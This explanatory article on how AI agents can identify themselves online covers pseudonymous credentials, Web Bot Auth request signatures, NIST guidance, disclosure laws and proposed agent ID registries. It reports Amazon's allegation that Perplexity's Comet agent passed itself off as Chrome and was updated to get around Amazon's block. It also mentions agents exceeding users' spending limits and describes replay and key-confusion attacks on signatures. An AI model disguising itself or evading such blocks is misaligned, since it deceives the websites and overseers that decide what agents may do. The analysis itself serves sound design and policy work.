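|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global key | Recognises the agent when it returns | Match all its visits | Knows whose key it is, and learns of visits if websites check with it | Can identify the woman and find her visits elsewhere |
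| Pairwise pseudonyms from a provider | Recognises the agent when it returns | Cannot match its visits | Knows who she is and which websites she uses | Can identify her, and find her visits elsewhere with the provider's help |
| Single-use tokens | Knows only that someone vouched for the agent | Cannot match its visits | Knows how many tokens she received, but not where she spent them | Reaches a dead end |
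| Group signatures | Knows only that the agent belongs to the group | Cannot match its visits | Knows who is in the group | Can identify the signer of any message the opener agrees to open |

If the agent only looks up fares, single-use tokens are enough, because the worst it can do is waste the airline's computing time. If it buys a ticket with a stolen card, the airline needs a way to trace the purchase to a person, which tokens alone don't provide. An agent should therefore use tokens for browsing and something traceable for purchases. The job board probably falls in between. It may need to ban an agent that floods employers with fake applications, and a pairwise pseudonym allows that.

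### Excluding a car without following it

Carmakers and governments have built a system of this kind for vehicles. Cars with vehicle-to-vehicle radios broadcast their position and speed about ten times a second to help avoid collisions. Each message needs a signature, or a prankster could fake an emergency stop on a motorway. But if each car used one permanent certificate, anyone with a few roadside receivers could track it.

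Under the American design, the Security Credential Management System, a car gets about 20 certificates for each week and switches between them. Several authorities share the work so that none can track a car alone. One knows which car is asking for certificates but can't see their contents. Another signs the certificates without knowing which car will get them. Two linkage authorities each contribute half of a hidden value in every certificate:

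linkage value = A(week, *j*) XOR B(week, *j*)

XOR is the exclusive-or operation, also used to disguise kill passwords, and *j* is the certificate's number within the week. A and B come from secret seeds that the two authorities keep for each car, and neither value is useful without the other.

If a car keeps sending false warnings, both linkage authorities release its seeds for the current week, and the system publishes them on a revocation list. Other cars use the seeds to calculate the linkage values of all the car's current and future certificates, and ignore its messages. Each week's seed is a hash of the previous one, so nobody can work backwards from the published seeds to link the car's earlier journeys. One entry on the list covers more than 1,000 certificates a year and doesn't contain the driver's name.

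This separates excluding a vehicle from identifying a person, and websites dealing with a misbehaving agent would often need only to exclude it. But there is little evidence from roads. In 2017 the US federal government proposed requiring the radios in new cars, but it withdrew the proposal in 2023. Engineers have built the system and American pilot projects have used it, but nobody has seen how well the authorities would stay separate if it covered hundreds of millions of cars and police forces were asking for the seeds.

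### Trackers that hid from their victims

Apple's AirTag, a Bluetooth tracker for keys and luggage, shows how unlinkability can harm people. Nearby iPhones pick up the tag's signal and report its location, encrypted so that only the owner can read it. A fixed identifier would let shops recognise the owner, so the AirTag changes its identifier about every 15 minutes when the owner is near and about once a day otherwise.

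After the launch in 2021, stalkers hid AirTags in people's cars and bags. To detect one, the victim's phone has to recognise that the same unknown tag has been nearby all day, which is the kind of matching that changing identifiers prevent. The slower daily change was a compromise that gave phones some hours to recognise a tag. But at first only iPhones gave alerts. People with Android phones had to rely on hearing the sound that a tag made after three days away from its owner, a delay that Apple soon cut to between 8 and 24 hours.

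Apple and Google published a joint draft standard for unwanted-tracking alerts in 2023 and began supporting it on iPhones and Android phones in May 2024. A tracker that follows the standard signals that it is away from its owner, so that a victim's phone can warn them. It also plays a sound when the person who finds it asks, and reveals a serial number that police can take to the manufacturer to trace the owner. Shops still can't use the tracker to follow its owner around.

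Alerts only detect trackers that follow the rules. In 2022 the security researcher Fabian Bräunlein built an imitation AirTag that switched rapidly between about 2,000 identifiers, and used it to track a consenting iPhone user for five days without triggering an alert.

Agents could cause a similar problem. If an agent sends someone 50 abusive messages, each with a new token, the recipient can't show that they came from one source or effectively block the sender. Using a different, fixed pseudonym for each recipient would solve this without letting recipients link the agent's activity by comparing pseudonyms. Designers would have to treat message recipients, and not just websites, as entitled to recognise a sender.

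### What still gives an agent away

Cryptography hides only the identifier, and Rescorla and Barnes note that websites may still recognise a bot by its network address or other fingerprints. Even with tokens, an agent on the woman's laptop shows all three websites the same home network address. Agents on an operator's servers don't reveal her home network address. Cloudflare complains that these agents share a small range of addresses and run identical software, which makes honest users hard to tell from malicious ones, but this also makes honest users harder to track.

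Purchases usually reveal a name. The airline needs the passenger's name for the ticket, and the pharmacy needs the patient's for the prescription. Card numbers and delivery addresses also match across shops, although some banks offer a different card number for each shop, so that only the bank can see them all. In the example, single-use tokens would protect the woman mainly while her agent was browsing. This protection is still useful because people look up many more medicines and jobs than they buy or apply for.

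An agent's behaviour can also link its visits. Three websites can easily match an agent that asks each of them about the same unusual dates within two minutes, and the calculation for combinations of traits also applies to its settings and habits. Juels made the same point about RFID hardware, arguing that even the best protocol is of little use if small manufacturing differences give each tag a recognisable radio signal.

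A token hides its user only among the others who could have sent it. If an issuer has 12 customers, a website with no other information has a one in 12 chance of guessing which one sent a token. A dishonest issuer can make the group even smaller by signing each customer's tokens with a different key. Customers can detect this if the issuer has to publish its keys and they can check that everyone gets the same one. More detailed credentials also shrink the group, because "approved Danish veterinary supplier" covers far fewer agents than "approved company".

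Websites may also refuse anonymous visitors. Stajano warned in the RFID debate that technical solutions matter little in practice if the parties' true interests conflict. A travel site that wants to charge customers different prices could accept single-use tokens and still require agents to sign in before showing them a fare.

Reputation is harder to reconcile with unlinkability because it depends on continuity. Suppose an agent selling second-hand furniture has 500 good reviews under its pseudonym at one marketplace, but none when it joins another. It could carry a credential stating that it has completed more than 100 sales, though an exact figure such as 503 might single it out. Bad reviews are harder to carry over, since an agent has no reason to present a credential that records them. If it can also get a new credential whenever it likes, it can return to a marketplace that banned it.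 To prevent that, the issuer has to limit each person to one credential, so it has to know who its customers are even if it never learns where they use their credentials.

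## What do AI agents reveal about themselves online today?

What an AI agent reveals about itself depends mostly on how it reaches a website. It may give a name that any program could copy, sign its requests with a cryptographic key, present a payment network's credential, or work inside its user's logged-in account, where the website may be unable to distinguish the agent from the user. Laws in the European Union, China and several US states require some AI systems to tell people they are dealing with an AI, but don't require an agent to tell a website who runs it.

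### A name anyone can copy

A web request usually includes a short piece of text, the User-Agent string, in which a program gives its name and version. An honest agent, such as the TravelBot in the Chicago example, can name itself there. But *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) points out that an impostor can send the same name.

Websites also use the user-agent string to decide which version of a page to send. Many agents run on Chromium, the open-source browser that Google Chrome is built on, so an agent may identify itself as Chrome to get a page that displays properly. A misleading string is therefore weak evidence that an operator has something to hide.

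Some operators publish a list of their network addresses so that a website can check whether a request came from one of them. This works poorly for an operator that rents its servers, because the cloud company owns the addresses and little ties them to the operator. An operator can buy its own block of addresses, but that is expensive, and the block may have a bad reputation from its previous user. An operator could also agree on a secret password with each website, which is manageable for a few business partners but not for every hotel in Chicago.

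The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has separate groups working on related problems. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, explains that the IETF's AI Preferences group is developing a way for publishers to state how AI systems may use their content, such as for training. That group does not try to identify visiting programs or check whether they followed the publisher's preferences. Another group, Web Bot Auth, is working on how a visiting program can prove its identity.

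### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth builds on HTTP message signatures, an existing standard for signing parts of a web request. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. Under their draft, the Chicago booking would work like this:

1. TravelBot's operator creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes at a fixed web address.
2. The agent lists what it will sign. The list must include the hotel's domain or the full address of the page, and the address where the operator publishes its keys. It also includes the time of signing, an expiry time, a fingerprint of the key and the label "web-bot-auth".
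3. The agent signs these items with the private key. It sends the signature, the list and the operator's address along with its request.
4. The hotel fetches the public key from that address, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature.
5. If the signature is valid, the hotel can record the operator's address and decide whether to allow, slow down or block its agents.

The identifier is the address where the operator publishes its keys, so the operator can replace an old key without losing the reputation it has built with the hotel.

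A signature that covers only the hotel's domain is valid for any request to that domain until it expires. The draft's sample signature lasts about three hours, and the draft recommends a maximum of 24. Someone who copied the signature from a room search could attach it to many fake bookings before it expired, and the hotel would blame TravelBot. Encryption stops most strangers from seeing the signature, but a company that relays the hotel's traffic could copy it. The agent can reduce the risk by also signing the page address, the type of request and a fingerprint of the content. The draft leaves the fingerprint optional because requiring it would force agents to finish producing content before sending any of it.

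A website can also blame the wrong agent if it checks signatures incorrectly. Suppose an attacker publishes a key at his own address and sends the hotel a properly signed request, so the hotel saves the key. He then signs a second request with the same key but gives TravelBot's address. If the hotel looks up the key without checking which address published it, the signature appears valid and the hotel attributes the request to TravelBot. TravelBot can't stop this by changing its keys, because the hotel never looks at them. The draft therefore requires websites to look up the address and the key as a pair.

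A successful check shows only that someone with a key published at that address signed those parts of the request. Meunier and Major write that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorized the request. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon its address and set up another. The draft is not meant to prevent this, because Meunier and Major designed it for honest operators who want websites to recognize their programs.

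The draft proposes that a bot's provider sign the bot's requests with the provider's own key. Customers who share that key are hard to tell apart by the key alone, but an operator could still give each customer a separate key.

The IETF has not approved the draft as a standard. The Web Bot Auth group has adopted it and is still revising it, and the September 2026 version expires in March 2027 unless the group replaces it. Companies are already using the draft. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests since 2025, and according to the draft, some deployments still send an older form of one of the draft's headers. A related proposal, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let an agent publish its purpose and expected rate of requests alongside its keys.

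### Payment credentials

Card networks have built their own credentials, mainly so that shops will accept purchases by agents. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, also uses HTTP message signatures. An agent's signature shows the shop whether the agent intends to browse or pay, and the agent can add details that let the shop recognise a returning customer. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, gives an agent a token that stands in for the customer's card number.

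This kind of credential reveals more than a Web Bot Auth signature does, because it links the agent to a particular cardholder, at least in the network's records. That link is useful in a dispute. If the woman in the Chicago example had set a $600 limit that the network enforced, the network could have declined the $900 charge.

Card networks already know where people shop and how much they spend. With agent credentials, they can also learn which agent made a purchase and perhaps what limits the customer set. The networks earn money from card payments, so they have a reason to make a card the usual way for an agent to show good faith. An agent that only compares prices doesn't need a card. A shop that demanded a payment credential from every visiting agent could learn about people who never bought anything.

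### Acting as the user

An agent can also use the woman's account, either with a password she gives it or in a browser where she has already signed in. The hotel then sees her account and learns a great deal about her, but possibly nothing about the agent.

In its post of 27 August 2026, NIST argued that sharing passwords with agents defeats the purpose of a login, which is to establish who did something and whether they were allowed to. The hotel's log would show the same sign-in at 14:02 and booking at 14:05 whether the woman booked the room herself, her agent booked it as she asked, her agent ignored her instructions, or a thief found her password in one of the agent's settings files and used it.

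This weakens non-repudiation, the assurance that people can't credibly deny what they did. NIST singles out financial transactions and the sharing of health information, where this assurance matters most. A customer could order a bank transfer and then blame her agent for it. If the agent really was at fault, she could have trouble proving it.

The same problem arises when an agent works on a computer without using a website. People often run agents under their own user accounts because it is convenient, particularly for writing software. If the agent then deletes a folder, the computer records the deletion as the user's. NIST suggests confining such an agent to a restricted part of the machine, which limits the damage it can do.

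NIST's main remedy is to give each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. The hotel's log would then show that an agent had made the booking on the woman's behalf. Existing standards can do much of this. OAuth, which is widely used, would let her give the agent limited access without revealing her password. A newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a service state permissions in more detail, so a hotel that supported it could receive the $600 limit as part of the permission.

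Asking the user to approve each step is a limited remedy, because a user who gets 40 requests a day learns to click "allow" without reading. NIST compares these requests to a known attack in which criminals send someone login prompts until the person approves one to make the prompts stop. The operator would have a record that she approved the $900 room, but it would be poor evidence that she had agreed to the price.

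NIST accepts that companies have little control over the agents their customers bring, and that people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is the easy one. I think this is the most important point in the post, though a method is only easy if websites accept it.

An agent that identifies itself and gets blocked works less well for its user than one that logs in with a password and passes for that user.

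### How many agents identify themselves?

Nobody can reliably measure what share of AI agents identify themselves online, because an agent mistaken for its human user isn't counted as an agent. Suppose a website gets 10,000 visits from agents that identify themselves, and its detection software flags another 5,000 visits as undeclared agents. By that count, two-thirds of agent visits are declared. But if the software catches only one in five undeclared visits, there were 25,000 undeclared visits, and the declared share is about 29%.

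The best-known traffic figures come from companies that sell related services to websites, and they include automated visitors other than AI agents. Imperva, which sells protection against bots, estimated that automated programs produced 51% of web traffic in 2024. Most of these programs were not AI agents. TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies for access, reported that AI bots made about one in 31 visits to the sites it monitors at the end of 2025, up from one in 200 at the start of the year. That figure includes programs that collect pages for AI systems as well as agents that carry out tasks. Both companies benefit from alarming numbers, and TollBit's customers are probably sites that AI companies particularly want to read.

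The 2025 AI Agent Index, by academic researchers with no such product to sell, is based on documentation rather than traffic. For 21 of the 30 agents it covered, the researchers found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent was an AI. Some of those agents may disclose it anyway, and the count gives a little-used agent the same weight as a popular one. The index still suggests that disclosure was far from standard when the researchers compiled it, and agents have spread quickly since then.

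### What the standards bodies have settled

NIST's work began with company-run agents. The February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues proposed a project on agents that help with office tasks, analyse security information, or write and deploy software. In each case, an organisation can control both the agent and the systems it uses. The paper left agents from untrusted outside sources for a possible later stage, so the initial project would not cover most of the Chicago hotel's problem.

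That was a reasonable place to start, since a company can issue credentials to its own agents without anyone else's agreement. The paper also raised the question of whether an agent's identifying information should stay fixed or change with each task. An employer may want a fixed identity so that it can audit an agent over several months, but a fixed identity would expose a consumer to tracking.

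The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. On 27 October NIST followed its August post with a second one, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, on the principles such systems should follow. These posts are guidance, and no company has to comply with them. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of the NIST centre responsible, still describes the project as a potential one and invites comments. ("SI" stands for superintelligence.)

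The IETF groups responsible for OAuth and for workload identity met jointly at the organization's 127th meeting, in San Francisco in November 2026. The workload identity group, WIMSE, works on how running programs identify themselves to each other. Flanagan, who took part, writes that the session examined a long-standing ambiguity in OAuth, whose client identifier can refer to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. People have not always made clear which they mean.

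If TravelBot creates a second agent to compare prices and both use TravelBot's identifier, the hotel can't tell which agent made a mistake. If each agent has its own identifier, the hotel can tell them apart but also gets a more detailed record of the user's activity. For a price search, the hotel may only need proof that the second agent has permission.

The meeting also included a session called AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability). It was a "Birds of a Feather" session, where IETF participants discuss whether a problem is ready for formal work but can't approve a standard.

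| Work | Stage at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| HTTP message signatures and OAuth 2.0 | Finished standards, not specific to AI agents |
| Web Bot Auth | Draft adopted by an IETF working group |
| WIMSE | Working group developing its standards |
| Agent card with purpose and request rate | Proposal |
| AUDIT | Exploratory discussion |
| NIST's agent identity project | Concept paper and guidance posts; project still under consideration |

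The finished standards let an agent sign a request or receive limited permission. There is still no agreement on how to follow a task through several agents from different companies, or on how much each company should learn about the user.

### What the law requires

Most disclosure laws protect a person who might mistake an AI for a human. The main examples are:

| Place | Rule | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
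| European Union | AI Act, Article 50, in force for this purpose since August 2026 | Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know it is an AI, unless this is obvious |
| China | Rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026 | Providers must make clear to users that they are interacting with an AI |
| California | Bot law of 2018 | Nobody may use a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote; clear disclosure avoids liability |
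| Utah | AI law of 2024, amended in 2025 | Businesses must disclose AI in a consumer transaction if the customer clearly asks; some licensed professions must do so unprompted in high-risk cases |
| Maine | Chatbot law of 2025 | Businesses may not let a chatbot mislead consumers into thinking it is human without telling them |

If the woman's agent calls a hotel in Paris and speaks to the receptionist, the European rule requires the agent's provider to have designed it so that the receptionist knows she is talking to an AI. If the agent fills in the hotel's online form instead, the rule doesn't require it to disclose anything to the hotel, because it is interacting with software. The rule doesn't require the agent to name its operator or its user in either case.

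Another gap in California's law is that it defines a bot as an online account whose actions are all, or nearly all, automated. An agent that occasionally uses the woman's own account probably isn't covered, because she does most things in the account herself. The laws therefore have the least effect on the agents that websites find hardest to recognise. The EU and China separately require companies to mark AI-generated content, but a hotel booking isn't that kind of content.

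### Amazon and Perplexity

A website's terms of use can require agents to identify themselves, and Amazon went to court over this in November 2025. It sued Perplexity, an AI search company, in a federal court in California under federal and state computer-misuse laws. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon alleged that Comet disguised this agent as an ordinary Chrome browser, and that after Amazon blocked the agent, Perplexity released an update to get around the block.

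Perplexity replied that the assistant acts for the customer and should have the same access. It accused Amazon of wanting people to see advertisements and paid placements that an agent would ignore. Amazon does have that interest, and it has its own AI shopping assistant. But it also has ordinary reasons to want to know when software is using a customer's account, such as investigating fraud and dealing with mistaken orders. Perplexity clearly has an interest in not identifying its agent, since Amazon could block an agent that identified itself.

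On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial. She found that Amazon was likely to show that Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. Later that month a federal appeals court put the order on hold. Neither ruling settled whether a customer's permission is enough for Comet to enter an account.

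The dispute is about permission as well as disclosure, since Comet could have identified itself in every request and still lacked Amazon's permission to use its site. If a shop can lawfully exclude any agent that identifies itself, customers lose some freedom to choose how they shop, and developers have a reason to hide their agents. If an agent needs only the customer's permission, a shop could still ask it to identify itself, and doing so would carry much less risk.

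## What would an agent ID contain, and who would issue it?

Most proposals combine an identifier with information about the agent, such as what software it runs on, who runs it, whom it acts for and what it is allowed to do. They differ on who should issue the ID. Candidates include the company that runs the agent, an independent registry, a government and the agent itself. An agent would need to show very little of this information on most visits to a website.

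### An ID for every instance

Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI companies give every agent instance its own ID. In an ID such as "travelbot4:8813", "travelbot4" would be the name of the system, which all its users share, and "8813" would be the number of the instance. The company would attach to each ID the system's technical documentation, a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. It would add the user's identity only where the stakes are high, such as when an agent works with critical infrastructure.

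The links between instances matter most in an example about phone scams. A user tells an agent to defraud people, and the agent creates sub-agents, perhaps at several AI companies, to make the calls. The telephone service records each sub-agent's ID. When victims complain, the police follow the links back to the first agent and ask its operator who the user is. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably trace internet addresses instead, so the IDs might only save time.

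Other people also need to be able to check an ID, because an attacker could alter one in transit, invent a false one, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Encryption and digital signatures can prevent all three, but they can't ensure that the information attached to an ID is accurate, and it may be out of date. As of April 2024, for example, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described it.

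AI companies have little reason to give their agents IDs that nobody asks for. Chan and colleagues expect governments and websites to create the demand. Governments could require IDs for large financial transactions, and websites could limit how many requests they accept from agents without one. Encrypted web connections spread in a similar way, partly because browsers warned people about sites that lacked them. But Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments, and they want websites to keep admitting agents without IDs.

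Chan and colleagues also concede serious privacy risks. An incident report that lists times and activities might reveal something about the user, even if the identifier is random. The operator's records connect IDs to accounts, and a hacker could steal those records or a government could demand them. Websites could log IDs as they log cookies, and could refuse people who resemble past fraudsters. Once IDs exist, companies may want to attach more information to them.

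The paper's last concern is that agents with IDs may come to deal mainly with one another, leaving people no real choice about whether their agents have IDs. Its recommendation to keep IDs optional may not prevent this, because a website can admit agents without IDs and still make those agents wait so long that nobody uses them.

### A registry and an agent profile

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose that a third-party registry hold the records. Their design came from an August workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. An agent registers under its principal and receives a pairwise pseudonym, so each website sees a different identifier. Hadfield and colleagues compare the pseudonym to a licence plate, which means little to a stranger but lets the registry find the person or company responsible.

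The registry also holds an "agent profile", which should normally contain:

- the agent's components, including its AI models, the tests they have undergone and the company that provides the agent
- the principal
- the authorization, meaning what the agent may do and who approved it
- other fields that suit the setting, such as a short description of what the agent is trying to achieve

A website or bank can choose to ignore the agent's identity, confirm only that the pseudonym exists, or ask for particular fields.

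Suppose the woman from the Chicago example asks her agent for a museum's opening hours. The museum's website can ignore the agent's identity, as an airline can when an agent only looks up fares. If thousands of agents arrive at once, the website could require a registered pseudonym and slow down any agent that returns too often, but it still wouldn't need the profile.

Now suppose she tells the agent to send $40,000 to a builder. The proposal doesn't specify amounts or exact checks, but the transfer might work like this:

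1. The agent shows the bank its pseudonym, and the registry confirms that it is genuine.
2. The bank asks for the authorization. The profile shows that the principal has approved one payment of $40,000 to this builder, this week.
3. The bank asks whether the principal is the holder of the account, and the registry confirms it.
4. The bank makes the payment and keeps the pseudonym with its records.

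The bank already knows its customer's name, so the agent doesn't have to supply it. If she later denies approving the payment, the bank has evidence that she did. The builder doesn't need to know that an agent was involved.

This arrangement is better than one ID for all purposes, but only the website can choose whether to run the checks. A travel site could ask for the principal's name before showing a fare, and the woman would have to agree or go elsewhere. Hadfield and colleagues want clear rules about who can use ID data and for what purpose. They also say the system could start without new legislation, which leaves it unclear who would enforce those rules in the meantime.

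The profile can also undo the pseudonym, since two websites that both receive a spending limit of $613 can probably tell they are dealing with the same agent. If websites query the registry directly, its operator can see where the agent goes. The proposal doesn't specify who would run the registry or how they would verify principals' identities.

### Agents that create their own identifiers

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a decentralised design, in which no single registry issues identifiers. The agent generates a pair of cryptographic keys and derives its identifier from the public key. Anyone can check the identifier by asking the agent to sign a random message. A blockchain, a database copied across many computers, records the identifier, its owner and a hash of the AI model.

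The owner also has an identifier and uses it to sign a statement of what the agent may do. In the paper's example, Alice lets a trading agent make trades of up to $50,000 for 30 days. Any trade above $10,000 has to wait about 13 minutes. A cancellation takes about four minutes to become final, so Alice has roughly nine minutes to notice a bad trade and stop it.

But nobody has to verify Alice's identity. Ramil and colleagues rely on identifiers that people already have, such as an email address or another self-made identifier. Her signature proves that whoever holds her key approved the agent. A victim who wants to sue her can't identify her from that key unless a bank, a government or some other trusted body has signed a credential linking it to her. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't make a pseudonymous owner pay, except from money the owner set aside in advance. A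 decentralised system that traces agents to real people therefore still needs somebody to check who those people are.

The design may also protect privacy less than the registry does. The agent in the example shows the same identifier to a trading platform and a supply-chain business, so the two could match their records. The agent could create a new identifier for each, but every registration carries a fee meant to stop people from creating agents in bulk.

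Ramil and colleagues also want to catch an operator that registers one model and secretly runs another. Suppose an agent's response time is normally 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15. The system raises an alert if the response time shifts by more than three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds, so a response time of 280 milliseconds would trigger it. A slow network could also trigger it, while a swap that changed the response time by only 30 milliseconds would pass that check. *AI Identity* rejects behaviour as a way to identify an instance, because the same prompt can lead to different actions. The two positions are compatible, because a change in response times may suggest that something is wrong with an agent without showing which of a thousand copies acted.

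Some projects mix the two approaches. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) describes a standard with three levels. Companies can begin with ordinary sign-in identifiers, move to decentralised ones with permissions that the owner can revoke, and then add permanent audit records. Vouched donated the standard and would probably benefit from its wide adoption, since the company sells identity verification.

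### Domain names and governments

Other designs use existing institutions. *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, 2026) describes DNSid, which would tie each agent to an internet domain name. Its developer belongs to Identity Digital, a company that runs domain-name registries. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* presents a similar draft specification with a public log of registrations. Domain names suit businesses, which usually have one already. A private person may not own one, and an agent that uses her domain will be recognisable everywhere.

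Estonia plans to issue the numbers itself. Stan (2026) reports in *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers* that the aim is to spare people from handing an agent their entire digital identity. Ilves (2026) explains in *Built for Delegation* that the plan only extends Estonia's existing system for identity and delegated authority and gives agents no legal personhood, contrary to some headlines about legal rights for bots. A state that already runs a population register can vouch for a principal more reliably than a start-up can, but it may also learn what its residents use agents for. Cao (2026) reports in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* that China is setting up its own unified identity system.

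### Forks, clones and sub-agents

An agent can easily become two agents, unlike a razor with serial number 6789. In Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, a fork of an agent inherits the original's whole conversation, instructions, tools and model. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), forking is on by default and Claude can start a fork on its own.

Copying an agent can copy its identifier too. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) gives the example of someone who copies an agent's files to two servers, so that both copies have the same ID. If one copy defrauds a hotel, the ID can't show which one did it, and banning the ID also bans the other copy.

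Chan and colleagues suggest rules for the commonest cases:

- If a user reloads a saved session, it keeps its old ID.
- If a session splits into two branches, each gets a new ID with a link to the original.
- If several instances combine, the result gets a new ID with links to all of them, because the originals may keep running.
- If someone retrains the system, its name changes and links to the old one.

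These rules work only when the operator knows what happened. A user can paste an old conversation into a new session, which breaks the link. The operator would have to compare the contents of users' sessions to detect this, and Chan and colleagues would consider such invasive measures only where the stakes are high.

Permissions also need rules. *L3M* (2026) describes a design in which a fork gets permissions no wider than those of its source. That is sensible, but it doesn't cap total spending. Suppose the woman's agent has a $600 limit and forks into three, and each copy books a $500 room. No copy has exceeded its limit, yet she owes $1,500. The copies need to draw on one shared budget.

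Merging agents creates a different problem. If two friends' agents combine to plan a holiday, the new agent has two principals, who may have set different limits. A profile with space for only one principal would mislead a hotel about who is responsible.

Registering every copy separately would be a poor solution. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) warns that identities for short-lived instances could add needless complexity and raise privacy concerns, and recommends separating the lasting agent from its current run. A registry could then keep one record for the household agent that spawned seventeen copies, and the operator could tell the copies apart in its own logs.

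Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", a company that people own and AI systems run, to avoid having to count copies. Every contract or payment would need the company's digital certificate, so a court could see which company had authorised a payment without working out which copy sent it. The certificate would lead to the human owners, whom the law would require to be identifiable. The company's AI managers could give sub-agents narrow permissions, and would have a reason to choose carefully because the company would pay for the sub-agents' mistakes.

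In August 2026 Argentina's Congress was considering a bill along these lines. An owner could still put a risky agent in a company with almost no money, leaving victims who know whom to blame but have nothing to collect. Hadfield and colleagues similarly worry that people could use legal personhood for agents to escape liability. Setting up a company is also a lot of work for someone who only wants an agent to book a hotel.

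### Model, operator, instance or task?

An ID can refer to several things, and each choice helps an investigator in a different way. The table assumes that nobody has forged the ID and that the operator keeps good records.

| The ID refers to | What an investigator can prove | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Which AI model was involved, and so whether many agents may share a fault | Very little about the user of a popular model |
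| Operator | Which company has the records | Little about one customer among a million, but it can identify a person who runs her own agent |
| Instance | Which copy acted, and what instructions it had | Everything that copy did, if websites share their records |
| Task | Which actions belonged to one job, including those of sub-agents | The whole job, such as a trip's flights, hotel and clinic visit, but not the next job |

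In the Chicago dispute, the task ID is most useful because it connects the $600 instruction to the $900 charge. The instance ID would matter if an attacker had hijacked one copy. The model ID would help only if many customers had the same complaint.

The operator could show the hotel only its own ID and a booking number, and keep the instance and task IDs in its logs. An investigator could then get those IDs from the operator, but the hotel couldn't use them to follow the customer elsewhere. This depends on the operator keeping honest logs, which it may not want to do if its own software was at fault. Aashis Luitel proposes a signed record of each task that other companies can check, which would make the logs harder to alter unnoticed.

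### Objections to agent IDs

It makes more sense to set the ID requirement by what an agent is doing, as both Chan and colleagues and Hadfield and colleagues propose, than by who uses it. A person's agent could then search anonymously but would need an ID to move $40,000. Some critics would instead require IDs only for the agents of businesses and governments. Companies already register, and a mistake by a company's agent can affect thousands of people, while a record of a private person's agent could reveal her illnesses and friends. This is a good argument against putting personal details in every ID. But private people also commit fraud, and a dishonest business would claim that its agent was personal, because a website can't tell whether an unlabelled agent is.

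IDs also don't show intent. Reyzelman (2026) argues in *Intent, Not Identity* that a website can use them to identify visitors but not to decide whether to let them in. That is true even of visitors with a spotless record, since a first-time fraudster may have one. Hadfield and colleagues allow a profile to include the agent's purpose, but a fraudster can write "holiday booking" there too. Honest users would fill it in truthfully and so lose more privacy. A bank does better to check the authorization, which it can verify, and to treat the ID as a way to find someone afterwards.

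The law can make a company responsible for an AI system, but an agent ID would help identify that company. A reader's comment at AI Frontiers, which published the registry proposal, questions the need for new infrastructure in the European Union because the law there already assigns responsibility. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that puts its name on a high-risk AI system, or substantially modifies one, takes on the provider's duties, whether or not it has registered. But the rule covers only high-risk systems, as the comment concedes, and a hotel with a fraudulent booking still has to find out which company is responsible.

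The objection that registration favours large firms is harder to answer. *Visibility into AI Agents* warns that services could shut out agents that don't come from approved companies, leaving people with agents that serve them badly. A big AI company can also spread the cost of compliance over millions of customers, but someone who runs an agent on her own computer can't. Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites free certificates automatically. The same approach would work for an ID that only proves control of a key or a domain name, but checking a person's identity costs more, and somebody would have to pay for it. Rules could require websites to accept any issuer that meets a published standard, but a small issuer would still have to convince thousands of websites that it met the standard.

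### Which fields does anyone need?

The Electronic Product Code on a razor's RFID tag described only the razor. It had no fields for the buyer's identity, permissions or purpose. An agent profile could contain all three. The table compares the two and suggests the minimum information each counterparty would need.

| Field | Equivalent in the product code | Museum search | Hotel booking | $40,000 transfer |
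|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Company | Not needed | Useful for complaints | Needed |
| Model and test results | Kind of product | Not needed | Not needed | Perhaps, if the bank accepts only tested agents |
| Instance | Serial number | Not needed | A booking number is enough | A pseudonym is enough |
| Principal | None | Not needed | The guest's name, which the hotel gets anyway | Proof that she holds the account |
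| Authorization | None | Not needed | Proof that the price is within her limit | Proof that she approved the amount and the payee |
| Purpose | None | Not needed | Not needed | Only if the law makes the bank ask |

The fields that the product code lacked are also the most sensitive. The bank has the strongest case for seeing them, but even the bank mostly needs yes-or-no answers. It can confirm that the principal holds the account without receiving her address, and that she approved the payment without seeing what else her agent is allowed to do.

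The most common version of the RFID product code had only 96 bits, so it had no room for details such as a customer's income. An agent's profile in a registry has no such limit, and fields are easy to add. Someone therefore has to decide which fields a website may ask for, and it shouldn't be a website that makes money from customer data.

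## Who should be able to find the person behind an agent's ID?

Ideally, nobody could look up the person behind an agent's ID on their own authority. A victim or an investigator would first have to persuade a court, and the person would eventually learn of the lookup. China has built an identity system for agents that hides people's identities from businesses but not from the state. Until 2018, anyone could see the details of an internet domain name's owner. Now people have to request them, and they often get nothing.

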